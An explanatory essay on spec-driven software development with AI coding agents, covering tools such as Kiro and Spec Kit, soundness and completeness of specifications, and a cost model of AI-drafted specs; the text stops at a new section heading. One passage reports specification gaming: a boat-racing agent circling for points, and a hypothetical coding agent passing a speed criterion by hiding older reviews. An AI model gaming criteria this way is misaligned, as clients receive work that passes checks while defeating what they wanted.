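# Spec-driven development and whether AI-drafted specifications can close the gaps in written criteria

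## Spec-driven development and the claim that written criteria are never complete

Spec-driven development is a way of making software in which a written specification, or spec, comes before the code and governs it. The spec sets out what the software must do. Engineers have recommended such documents for about fifty years, but most projects have managed without them because they took a long time to write and soon went out of date. Since 2025, an AI system has usually drafted the spec from a short request, and an AI agent has written the code once a person has read and approved the draft. Amazon released Kiro, a code editor for spec-driven development, on 14 July 2025. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, followed on 2 September with Spec Kit, a free toolkit announced in the post *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025). A third tool that is often mentioned is OpenSpec, from Fission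 AI.

### Coding agents and the intent that stays in the chat

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and tests code over many steps with little human help. Earlier AI tools completed a line or a short block and waited for the programmer to accept it. An agent takes a goal, works through the repository (the folder that holds a project's files and their history) and returns a finished change, while the programmer mostly supervises.

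The quickest way to use an agent is to describe the goal in a chat, look at the result and ask for changes. Programmers call this vibe coding, a phrase that Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, gives a small example of how it goes wrong. Someone asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both are fair readings of the request. A typical language model picks the first. The code runs and looks tidy, but it is wrong for anyone who meant the second. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap.

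GitHub warns that with a prompt like "add photo sharing to my app", the model has to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Some of the guesses will be wrong, and the user often finds out late in the build.

When a chat ends, the record of what the user wanted is also lost. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, point out that if intent is stated only in a chat session, colleagues cannot review it and the next agent cannot read it. Swaminathan and Singh, in *Introducing Kiro*, Amazon's launch post, complain that nobody writes down the assumptions the model makes or how the user steers it away from some of them. The code then becomes what Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) calls the de facto specification, and a newcomer who wonders whether some behaviour is deliberate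 has only the code to consult.

AI agents made individual developers in Microsoft's IT department faster, but its teams worked about as fast as before. In *Engineering the Frontier Firm*, Orint and Hirning (2026) attribute this to handoffs between people, each of which opens a gap in intent. They describe how the department moved to specs that record the business purpose and acceptance criteria before implementation begins.

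### From a one-line request to tested code

In Swaminathan and Singh's worked example, an online craft shop needs customer reviews. The user types "Add a review system for products", and the rest of the example follows from that line.

Kiro first drafts a requirements document made up of user stories, which are short statements of what some kind of user wants to do and why. In this case they cover viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews. Each story has a list of acceptance criteria, which are checkable conditions that the finished work must meet before the client accepts it. Kiro writes them in EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a fixed pattern of the form "WHEN this happens, THE SYSTEM SHALL do that". In the web form example from Kiro's *Feature Specs*, when a user submits invalid data, the system shall display validation errors next to the relevant fields. For the craft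 shop, a criterion might require the system to refuse a review that has no star rating. Kiro's user did not ask for that and may never have thought of it. Amazon promotes the draft as a way to expose such assumptions while they are still easy to change.

Then the user reads the draft. Kiro's current documentation describes a review window where the user comments on exact passages and sends all the comments back at once. The documentation also describes an optional analysis that checks the requirements for contradictions, ambiguities and gaps.

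Once the user approves, Kiro examines the existing code and drafts a design document, with diagrams of how data moves through the program, database tables, and definitions of the interfaces between its parts. It then writes a list of tasks, each linked to the requirements it serves. The tasks specify which tests to write, what the page shows while it loads, how it looks on a phone, and how to make it accessible to people with disabilities. The agent works through the tasks, and the user can inspect each change as a list of added and deleted lines. The tests also come from the requirements, since the WHEN/SHALL pattern lets the agent turn each criterion directly into a test case.

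Deriving the design, tasks and tests from the requirements document is convenient, but anything the document omits will probably be missing from them too, unless somebody notices the gap.

### How Kiro and Spec Kit differ, and how long a spec lives

Spec Kit's process is much like Kiro's, but Spec Kit is a set of commands added to the user's existing coding agent rather than a separate product. It supports more than thirty agents. It also starts a step earlier, with the user and the agent writing a constitution, a list of principles for the whole project (on code quality or testing standards, for instance) that every later change should follow.

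After that, the user gives one command per stage. In the sample project that comes with GitHub's *Spec Kit*, the user gives the "specify" command a few sentences about a photo organiser with albums grouped by date, drag and drop to rearrange them, and no nested albums. The user then gives the "plan" command technical preferences, such as few libraries and a local database. The agent expands each into a full document, breaks the plan into tasks and carries them out. A newer command, "converge", compares the code with the documents and adds whatever is missing as new tasks. The user repeats the last steps until "converge" finds nothing more.

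| | Kiro | Spec Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rules for the project | Optional "steering" files | A constitution, which comes first |
| What to build | Requirements document | Spec, from the "specify" command |
| How to build it | Design document | Plan |
| Work list | Tasks | Tasks |
| Human approval | Between phases, unless the user chooses Quick Spec | The user starts each step |
| Check after coding | Optional tests that Kiro derives from the requirements | "Converge" command |

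The makers of these tools describe a human checkpoint as part of the method, but a user can pass through it in a second or switch it off. In Quick Spec mode, Kiro asks some clarifying questions, then generates all three documents in one pass with no approval in between. Amazon recommends this mode for familiar features where the user trusts the output. In Spec Kit, approval amounts to typing the next command. OpenSpec requires no approval at all, according to a comparison of the tools' manuals by Agarwal and colleagues.

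Spec-driven development also varies in what happens to the spec once the code works. Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts the practice into three levels in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*. Her terms have caught on, and Piskala (2026) bases a practitioner's guide, *Spec-Driven Development*, on the same three levels.

- **Spec-first:** the team writes a spec, uses it for the task at hand, and may then throw it away.
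- **Spec-anchored:** the team keeps the spec and goes on using it, with updates, as the feature changes.
- **Spec-as-source:** people edit only the spec and never touch the code, which a machine regenerates.

Every tool Böckeler looked at was at least spec-first, and in autumn 2025 she thought Kiro and Spec Kit were mostly only that. GitHub advertised Spec Kit's specs as living documents, but the tool opened a new branch (a separate line of work in the project's history) for each one, which suggested to her that a spec lasted only as long as one change request. By the time of the later study by Agarwal and colleagues, Kiro kept one living spec per feature, OpenSpec kept living specs next to an archive of past changes, and Spec Kit left the choice to the team.

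Spec-as-source remains rare in ordinary software. The company Tessl has experimented with it, placing a warning at the top of each generated file not to edit it. Piskala notes that carmakers have long worked this way with Simulink, a modelling tool that generates certified control code nobody edits by hand.

The consequences of an incomplete spec depend on the level. A spec-first team that discovers an omission can fix the code without updating the spec, but a team working at the spec-as-source level has to fix the spec, because there is nowhere else to make the change.

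### Who writes and who approves

GitHub tells developers, "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." At each phase, the developer is supposed to check whether the spec captures what she wants to build, whether the plan respects real-world constraints, and whether the AI missed anything.

Practice matches the first half of that line. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, nearly all of whom told an agent what they wanted, had it draft the spec, and reviewed the draft. They wrote specs themselves mainly for the most uncertain work.

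The second half is a lot of work for the reader. When Böckeler gave Kiro a small bug to fix, it drafted four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria, and one of the stories was about category formats that nobody had introduced yet. Spec Kit generated so many repetitive files for a medium-sized feature that she would rather have reviewed code. GitHub knew about the problem from the start and used its launch post to ask users for ideas on making "walls of text" less tedious to read.

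However, only the user can make the final judgement about whether a spec is right. Lahiri observes that code can be tested against a spec, but a spec can be checked only with the user, because the intent behind it exists only in the user's head. Another model can find a contradiction between two criteria, but it can't determine that the owner of the craft shop wants only verified buyers to leave reviews if she has never told anyone.

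### How far the practice has spread

Agarwal and colleagues also built a corpus of specs, SpecMine, which held 470,795 spec files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories as of July 2026. Developers first added 92% of those files to their repositories in 2026. The researchers counted Kiro's requirements documents separately because Kiro uses different file names. Including them brings the total to 503,767 specs in 85,300 repositories. These counts exclude private company code.

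These numbers need some discounting. One app generator, caffeine.ai, accounts for 13,749 of the repositories, one for each app it produced. Only 923 of the 73,030 have 100 or more stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), and many of the rest are tutorials, copies of templates and one-off experiments.

The makers also report large figures. Singh reports in *One year of Kiro* that more than 100,000 developers tried the editor within five days of its launch, and GitHub counted more than 106,000 stars for Spec Kit by late May 2026. Sustained public use is much harder to find. When Agarwal and colleagues kept only repositories with at least ten stars, an open-source licence and ten separate commits to the specs, OpenSpec fell from 8,926 repositories to 165, Spec Kit from 10,619 to 71, and Kiro from 12,497 to 13. The filter mixes popularity with persistence, so it does not show how many users gave up,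 but it does suggest that the headline total mostly measures first attempts.

### The incompleteness thesis

An older claim about written instructions, which can be called the incompleteness thesis, challenges spec-driven development. The claim is that written criteria for open-ended work always leave out part of what the client wants. However long the list, some result will meet every item on it and still be something the client would reject.

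Piskala's guide unintentionally illustrates the thesis. To show what a spec adds, Piskala rewrites the photo-sharing request in four sentences. Users can upload JPEG or PNG photos of up to 10 megabytes. The photos go into Amazon's cloud storage under keys that begin with the user's ID. Only the uploader can delete a photo, and the system shrinks each one to at most 1,024 pixels on upload. Piskala considers this enough for the AI to match the intent. But the feature is photo *sharing*, and none of the four sentences specifies who may see the photos. A fifth sentence would fix that, but according to the thesis, there would always be another gap.

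The claim that written criteria are never complete came to AI from the economics of contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a designer who specifies what an AI system should do with an employer who writes a contract. A complete contract would fix what happens in every state of the world, and in practice nobody writes one. People cannot foresee every case, they do not think it worth the effort to write clauses for all the cases they can foresee, and they cannot describe some of what they care about in terms a court could check. Even an order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts are therefore "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete", and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people write for AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons.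 *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models and calls complete contracts practically infeasible.

Saying that written criteria are "usually, and maybe necessarily" incomplete is weaker than saying they always are, and the difference matters for whether AI drafting can help. If specs are incomplete because drafting them takes too much work, making drafting easier should help. If they are incomplete because people cannot foresee or express everything they want, it is less clear that easier drafting would help.

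Incomplete contracts between people mostly work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A builder will hang doors that open even if the contract doesn't require it. When written criteria don't cover a choice, a coding agent also fills the gap, using a default that may be what the client would have picked.

A gap in the criteria is worse when an agent gains from it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes specification gaming, or reward hacking, as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain its reward, often by optimizing the objective exactly as its designers wrote it. In the standard example, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield retell, OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to race. The system found that it could score highly by spinning in circles around the targets on the course, so it never finished the race, though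 it broke no written rule.

That system was still in training, but the problem also occurs after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the same tendency in models in use, across eight settings, three of them coding tasks, and *SpecBench* (2026) looks for it in long software projects. For a coding agent, the stated criteria are the acceptance criteria and the tests. Suppose the craft shop's spec requires reviews to load within one second. An agent could comply by loading only the three newest reviews, and the work would pass if no criterion required the older ones to stay reachable. An agent that optimizes for the stated criteria has no reason to protect an unstated wish, and it can sometimes meet the criteria better by sacrificing that wish.

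AI drafting gives people a new reason to doubt the incompleteness thesis. Agarwal and colleagues remark that someone can now draft a spec in minutes, in conversation with the agent that will implement it, and that the burden that kept specs out of most projects "may no longer apply". Two positions follow, which have no common name in the sources, so their labels, like "incompleteness thesis", are coined here. The cheap-closure argument is that specifications are now so easy to draft that people can close the gap with little effort. The relocation objection is that AI drafting moves the gap into a long document that people review too shallowly to find it.

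## What it means for a specification to be incomplete

Whether AI drafting closes the gap or only moves it depends on what counts as a gap. Let I be the set of results the client would accept, and S the set of results that meet all the spec's criteria. The spec is sound if it allows every result the client would accept (I ⊆ S), and complete if it rules out every result the client would reject (S ⊆ I).

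A specification is incomplete if it accepts incorrect work and unsound if it rejects correct work. The terms vary between papers. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) calls soundness "correctness". *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification "too weak" if it accepts incorrect programs and "too strong" if no correct program can satisfy it.

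Adding a criterion can only shrink S. A longer spec may therefore be more complete, but any criterion the client does not want makes it unsound. For example, Kiro answered a small bug report with a user story about category formats that nobody had introduced, and a good fix could have failed that spec.

### Working through "remove duplicates"

The request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which comes from the HumanEval set of programming problems for testing language models, has two fair answers, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) reports that the programmer in the original problem wanted 1, 3, 4. If the client does too, then I contains only that list for this input, but the request allows both, so the request is sound but incomplete.

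A postcondition, a condition that a function's output must satisfy whenever the function finishes, can settle which output is correct. GPT-4 drafted one for Endres and colleagues that requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. The number 2 occurs twice in the input, so the output 1, 2, 3, 4 fails and 1, 3, 4 passes.

That settles which reading the client meant, but an empty list also passes, since it has no numbers to break the rule. Lahiri's fuller postcondition also requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the output, so the empty list now fails. The lists [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4] still pass, and a client who wants the original order and no repeats needs a third condition to exclude them.

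| Condition on the output | What it admits for 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anything | Yes | No |
| "Remove duplicates" | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4 | Yes | No |
| Every number in it occurs exactly once in the input | 1, 3, 4, but also 1, 3 or an empty list | Yes | No |
| The same, and no such number is missing | 1, 3, 4, but also 4, 3, 1 or 1, 1, 3, 4 | Yes | No |
| The same, in the original order and without repeats | Only 1, 3, 4 | Yes | Yes |
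| One copy of each number, in the original order | Only 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | No |

The last row corresponds to a real mistake. Lahiri reports that in a later version of the problem, where the task was again to drop the repeated numbers, GPT-4 wrote a spec for keeping one copy of each. That spec is precise, but a program that met it would give the client the wrong list whenever a number repeated.

The complete spec needs three conditions to define a function that fits on one line of Python. Few clients would specify the list's order, though most would be annoyed to get it back scrambled.

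### Measuring completeness without code

A measure of completeness is most useful if it does not need a program, because a team can then test the spec before any code exists. Endres and colleagues devised a measure that did need programs. They had a language model write many attempts at a problem, kept the faulty ones, and counted how many a postcondition caught.

Lahiri uses faulty outputs instead of faulty programs. The method starts with a few tests, each pairing an input with its correct output. To check soundness, it tests whether the spec holds for every pair. A script then alters each correct output in up to five ways, and the completeness score is the share of altered outputs that the spec rejects. The alterations are crude: true becomes false, a whole number goes up or down by a random amount from 1 to 10, a string gains or changes a character, and a list loses an element or gains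 a random one.

Take the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 again, with the right output 1, 3, 4. Five alterations of this sort would be:

- 1, 3
- 3, 4
- 1, 2, 3, 4
- 1, 3, 4, 9
- 1, 1, 3, 4

GPT-4's single condition rejects the list with the 2 and the list with the 9, because neither number occurs exactly once in the input. It accepts the other three, so it scores 2/5, or 0.4. Lahiri's two-part postcondition also rejects the two shortened lists and scores 0.8. Adding a rule against repeats raises the score to 1.

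A score of 1 does not prove that a spec is complete. Dropping or inserting one element never merely reorders a list, so a spec with the rule against repeats but no rule about order would score 1 and still admit 4, 3, 1. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes the same limit for a related test, whose judgements hold only for the behaviours tested. A score below 1 is not always a fault either, because a good spec should accept a reordered list if the client does not care about order. Lahiri uses a fraction instead of a pass mark to allow for inputs with several correct outputs.

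Later researchers have chosen the wrong outputs more carefully. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible ones, such as results that are off by one. Feng and colleagues search at random for any other output that the spec would accept. In one of their examples, a function decides whether a list is a rotation of a sorted list. The draft spec required the list to have this property if the function returned "true" but set no condition for "false", so a function that always returned "false" would have passed. The search found this gap before anyone had written the function, and the same method exposed defects in about a tenth of the reference specs in two published benchmarks.

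All these methods need correct outputs to start from. Correct outputs are available for a list function, but nobody has a set of correct review pages for the craft shop, or a simple rule for turning a correct page into an incorrect one.

### Five kinds of gap

A completeness score shows how much unwanted work gets through, but not why, and whether better drafting would help depends on the reason. A spec can leave out a detail without being incomplete. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes details the user has decided but not conveyed, or has yet to decide, from details for which any reasonable choice would satisfy her. If the owner of the craft shop would be happy with any shade of gold for the rating stars, the spec doesn't need to specify the shade.

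The simplest gap occurs when the spec leaves out something the client knows. For example, the owner wants reviews only from verified buyers, but the spec omits this requirement. One more sentence would close the gap, once she remembers or somebody asks.

Some omissions do no harm because a reader can guess what is missing. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%, but the models' accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had agreed on something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. A coding agent fills gaps in a spec with similar guesses. If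 contracts are any guide, a spec can safely omit much of what most clients would want, and most needs to record where this client differs from them.

An ambiguous specification covers the point but can be read in more than one way, as "remove duplicates" can. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark built from descriptions of research ideas, distinguishes omission from ambiguity by whether a needed part of the description is absent or is present with several plausible meanings. Rewording removes an ambiguity once the client says which reading she meant.

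A spec can also contradict itself or leave a case without a rule. Suppose one criterion lets customers edit their reviews at any time and another forbids any change to a published review. No result meets both, so S is empty. Such a spec is complete by the definition above, because it admits nothing the client would reject, but it is useless because it admits no results at all. Now suppose a different spec requires the system to publish four- and five-star reviews at once and hold one- and two-star reviews for the owner to read, but has no rule for three-star reviews. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) classes this as incompleteness, since the description does not define a response for every kind of input.

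A better document could remove both faults, and they are easier to find than an omission because the evidence is on the page. A careful reader who has never met the owner can spot the missing three-star rule, and software called a solver can find some contradictions. Not all such faults are worth repairing. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) sets aside a missing rule if the specified software can never reach the case, or if every permitted behaviour would look the same from outside.

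Preferences that the client forms only on seeing results are harder to deal with. The owner may have no view on the order of reviews until she sees a furious one-star review at the top of a test page. She wasn't indifferent when she approved the spec, since she would have rejected that page, but she had no answer to put in it. Brooks, a software engineer, treated this as normal in *No Silver Bullet* (1987). He thought it "really impossible" for clients to specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

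Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) found something similar in *Beyond expert users*, when they asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person faced ten questions, one per feature, and could answer or ask for help. Nobody answered all ten unaided. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Counting any written answer as a preference is a lenient measure, but the study does show that a direct question often comes before people are ready to answer it.

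People also revise criteria they have already written down. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine developers graded a language model's outputs against their own criteria. Two of them had required all the items the model extracted from a text to be proper nouns. After seeing the outputs, both wanted to relax "all" to "most". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since they changed in response to the particular outputs the developers saw.

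Better wording cannot remove this gap in advance. Sketches or sample pages in a spec may help the client discover some of her preferences earlier, but she can write them down only after she has seen something. People can also recognize a good result without being able to explain what makes it good. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell."

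The last source of gaps is circumstances that nobody foresaw, like the hurricane that destroys the pea crop. In the craft shop's case, a supplier might recall a glaze as unsafe while the mugs still have old five-star reviews. The spec can cover recalls once someone thinks of them, but nobody can tell when the list of such events is complete. The spec could include a general clause requiring the system to hold anything unusual and ask the owner, which covers every case by postponing the decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe similar contracts, which the parties leave incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate, or to have a third party fill in the terms, when they know more.

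The thesis that specifications are always incomplete therefore has to rest on unforeseen circumstances and on preferences that the client has not formed or cannot put into words. Omissions, ambiguities, contradictions and missing rules may be very common, but they are not inevitable.

### A theorem and "make onboarding easier"

For some tasks, a person can write down the whole criterion. Lean is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its own language. If the task is to prove a theorem, the criterion is the theorem's statement in Lean, and any proof that passes the check satisfies it.

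The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a recent case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of it in Lean's library before anyone had a proof. Levent Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines on 20 November 2026, and other Lean users confirmed within a day that it was valid and proved exactly the library's statement, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Nobody had needed to foresee the proof's length or methods.

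Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That version has no valid proof, so the criterion would reject every proof of the real theorem. An expert can spot this mistake at a glance, but other statements take far more reading. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library.

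The criterion is also complete only for a client who wants just a valid proof. A mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true could reasonably be disappointed by 17 million lines of Lean.

Suppose a client asks a coding agent to "make onboarding easier", where onboarding means the steps that get a new user started with a product. The team could require that onboarding take at most three screens and under two minutes, and that nine in ten people finish it. An agent could meet all three criteria by deleting questions that the product needs answered, leaving new users lost the next day. The team could add a criterion against that, which would shrink S a little. But "easier" might mean fewer steps or clearer ones, the client may dislike a three-screen version once she tries it, and eventually someone will sign up in circumstances that the team never considered. Unlike the mathematician,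 who could state her criterion before any acceptable proof existed, the client will mostly have to recognize a good result when she uses it.

This explains Lahiri's point that a spec can be checked only with the user. Anyone can read the spec and work out what S contains, at least in principle, but I consists of the client's own verdicts. Tests are a sample of those verdicts, and the sample can be wrong. When Lahiri tried the output-alteration measure, a good spec for cubing a number failed the soundness check because someone had copied the expected cube of 5 as 25. The check could show that the spec and the test disagreed, but not which was wrong. Anyone who knows arithmetic can find that error, but only the owner of a craft shop can decide how its reviews should be ordered, and she may need to see the page first.

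## The argument that AI drafting closes the gap cheaply

Someone who makes the cheap-closure argument can grant that only the client can judge a spec. The claim is that judging a draft takes far less work than writing one, and that AI has made drafts almost free. No single source sets the argument out in full, but it needs four premises:

1. Written criteria are incomplete mainly because writing them costs too much.
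2. AI drafts supply what a human author would leave out.
3. People can check a draft more cheaply than they could write one, and they do check it.
4. Agents build what the person approved.

If the effort of writing is not the main cause of gaps, making drafting easier does not address the main cause. If AI drafts have the same gaps as human ones, the client gains only speed. If nobody checks the draft, the AI's wrong guesses end up in the approved spec. Even a perfect spec is not much use if the agent departs from it.

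### Who holds each premise

Agarwal and colleagues come closest to premise 1 when they remark that the effort that kept specs out of most projects may no longer be an obstacle. They hedge the remark, and it concerns a slightly different problem. The effort of writing can explain why a team has no spec at all, whereas premise 1 is about gaps in the specs that people do write. Podjarny (2025), who founded Tessl, is more confident in *How Tessl's Products Pioneer Spec-Driven Development*. He reassures readers who think that plans, specs and tests sound like a lot of work that Tessl designed its framework so that "it's your agent that works harder - not you".

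Amazon asserts premise 2. According to Swaminathan and Singh, Kiro's acceptance criteria cover the edge cases that developers typically handle when they build from basic user stories. If so, the drafts should be good on ordinary requirements and weaker where a client wants something unusual. Language models showed this pattern when Arbel and Hoffman had them guess hidden contract terms. OpenSpec's founder, Tabish, also thinks missing detail is the main problem. In *OpenSpec the spec framework for coding agents*, Tabish blames "underspecification" rather than the model for code that fails to match what engineers wanted.

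GitHub states premises 3 and 4 most plainly. In its launch post, it tells users not to leave a phase until they have fully validated the work, and promises that an agent with a spec and a plan "knows what to build, how to build it, and in what sequence". In Tessl's definition of spec-driven development, which Böckeler quotes, agents also generate code to match the specs. Practitioners sound less sure about the checking. Miller, who makes tools for C# programmers, writes in *What I think so far about Spec Driven Development* (2026) that the most common version of the practice is just longer and more structured text files, "hopefully reviewed" before an agent gets them.

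A freeCodeCamp tutorial defends specs by arguing that the agent will make the same decisions either way, and a spec lets the user make them first instead of discovering them during testing. That is a good defence of specs that people write, but when an AI writes the draft, the AI still decides first and the user gets a chance to object. Podjarny describes agents doing this when he says they capture what *they* intend to build in a spec before they start coding.

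### Counting the errors that move into the document

GitHub argues that vague prompts force the model to guess. If the same model drafts a spec from the same vague prompt, it still has to guess, but the guesses go into the spec instead of the code. A simple mathematical model with made-up numbers gives an idea of how much this matters.

Suppose the craft shop's owner cares about 40 decisions on the review page and states 10 of them in her request. The agent has to use defaults for the other 30, and they match her wishes 80% of the time. On average, 6 of the 30 are wrong (30 × 0.2), and she finds out when she uses the page.

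Now suppose she asks for a spec first. The AI's draft states 24 of the 30 open decisions. It uses the same guesses as before, so 4.8 of those statements are wrong. The remaining 6 decisions stay unstated, and the agent gets 1.2 of them wrong when it builds the page. There are still 6 errors, but four-fifths of them are now in a document the owner is about to approve.

The rest depends on her catch rate, which is the share of the wrong statements that she finds and corrects.

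| | Wrong statements she approves | Wrong defaults nobody wrote down | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spec | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Draft, catch rate 0% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Draft, catch rate 30% | 3.36 | 1.2 | 4.56 |
| Draft, catch rate 90% | 0.48 | 1.2 | 1.68 |

If she approves the draft unread, she gets the same page she would have got without it. At a catch rate of 30%, she has to read 24 statements, about 19 of them already correct, to remove about one and a half errors. A catch rate of 100% would still leave 1.2 errors, because in the model she corrects only what she sees on the page. That assumption is a little harsh, since readers sometimes notice omissions.

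More generally, if the draft states a share *s* of the open decisions and the catch rate is *c*, the number of errors left is 6 × (1 − *s* × *c*). In the table *s* is 0.8. Because the two numbers multiply, a thorough draft does little for a careless reader. It can even leave more errors if its length makes the reader less careful. If the AI states all 30 open decisions instead of 24, but the longer document lowers the owner's catch rate from 30% to 20%, she ends up with 4.8 errors instead of 4.56.

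This form of the relocation objection assumes that drafting doesn't change the quality of the guesses, which may underestimate the tools. A model that has to list the cases before it writes any code may think of better answers than it would while coding. If the statements in the draft were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, only 2.4 of the 24 would be wrong, and the total would fall to 3.6 even if nobody read the draft. That is a bigger gain than a 30% catch rate gives. Drafting can also prompt questions to the client, and some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study valued the agent's questions. If the owner answers questions about five more decisions, 25 remain for the AI to guess, and the expected errors drop from 6 to 5 before the draft is written.

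The model also weights all errors equally, but an approved error may be worse than an unstated one. *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026), which the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow republished from the technical publisher O'Reilly, warns that a fault is harder to diagnose when an agent has faithfully followed a flawed spec. The code is coherent and may pass every check, because the mistake is in the spec that both are based on. Agarwal and colleagues add that when one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all three. For example, the craft shop's page might let anyone post a review, though the owner wants reviews only from verified buyers. A colleague may suspect an oversight if no document mentions who can post, but will probably assume that the owner chose this if an approved criterion allows it and a passing test confirms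 it.

Whether the draft saves work depends on the catch rate, *c*, and on how much harder an approved error is to find and fix than an unstated one. Suppose an unstated error takes 1 unit of work and an approved error takes *w* units. The total is then 4.8 × (1 − *c*) × *w* + 1.2 with the draft and 6 without it, and the two are equal when *w* = 1/(1 − *c*). At a catch rate of 30%, the draft does more harm than good once an approved error takes more than about 1.43 times as much work as an unstated one. At 90%, the threshold rises to ten times, so a team that reviews carefully has much more room for errors that are hard to fix than a team that skims.

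### Whether writing cost is the main cause of gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield gave three causes for incomplete contracts: the effort of writing them, limited foresight, and wishes that people cannot express in checkable terms. Premise 1 amounts to assuming that the effort of writing outweighs the other two.

*The spec driven development triangle* (2026), a published talk by Drew Breunig, examines some of the more ambitious attempts to have agents build software from specs and tests, including a version of the Bash command line in TypeScript and a Python interpreter in Rust. All of these attempts relied on large test suites that other people had already written for existing software. Breunig concludes that specs and tests are not "free or easy".

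But writing a specification involves both working out what it should say and putting that into words. AI drafting clearly reduces the work of putting it into words. Several programmers have argued that working out what to say was always the larger part, and that an agent cannot do it for the client.

Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the programming blog Haskell for all, argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that any document precise enough to generate working software reliably has to resemble a program, so the people who write it have not escaped the precision that programming demands. Her main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that watches a team's task board and starts a coding agent on each open task. OpenAI offers it as software that anyone can generate from a document. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes it as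 "technically just a SPEC.md file". Gonzalez found that this file is itself close to a program. It lists database fields with their types and gives a formula for the wait after a failure, which starts at 10 seconds and doubles after each further failure, up to a default maximum of five minutes. Later sections contain procedures in pseudocode, a notation halfway between English and a programming language.

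The spec is about one sixth the size of OpenAI's Elixir version of Symphony, and Gonzalez already considers the spec long. The smaller size could also be an advantage, since a person who reviews the spec has a sixth as much to read. Length is a weaker objection to AI drafts than to human ones, because an agent can produce a long document in minutes, so the burden falls on the reader rather than the writer.

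Gonzalez also followed OpenAI's suggestion and asked Claude Code to build Symphony from the spec, choosing Haskell, a less common language. The result had several bugs. After she prompted Claude to fix them, Symphony ran without error messages but made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty repository. She compares this with YAML, a text format for configuration files. Its specification is very detailed and comes with tests, yet most programs that read YAML don't follow it completely.

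Her build was a single attempt with a model from March 2026, and she doesn't separate gaps in the spec from the agent's failures to follow it. The YAML example has a similar problem. If programmers depart from a very detailed spec, that counts against premise 4 more than premise 1.

Her argument about thought is harder to answer. People used to write specs before coding, she argues, because it made them stop and think critically about the project. Someone who uses AI drafting to save time is likely to skip that thinking and end up with something that looks like a spec but hasn't been worked out. She thinks parts of Symphony's document read this way, as a "grab bag" of sentences written without a grasp of the larger purpose. Agarwal and colleagues offer some support, suggesting that the benefit of a spec over vibe coding may come less from the agent having the document than from the developer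 having worked out her goals before delegating the work. If they are right, some of the effort that AI drafting saves was useful.

Reading a draft might make people think just as hard. One practitioner in the same interviews reads the agent's spec while asking, "is that what I want?" Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment that would help settle this. Developers would do the same tasks with a spec that the agent receives, with a spec they write but withhold from the agent, and with no spec. If the withheld spec helped as much as the one the agent received, the benefit would come from the thinking.

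### Dijkstra on instructions in ordinary language

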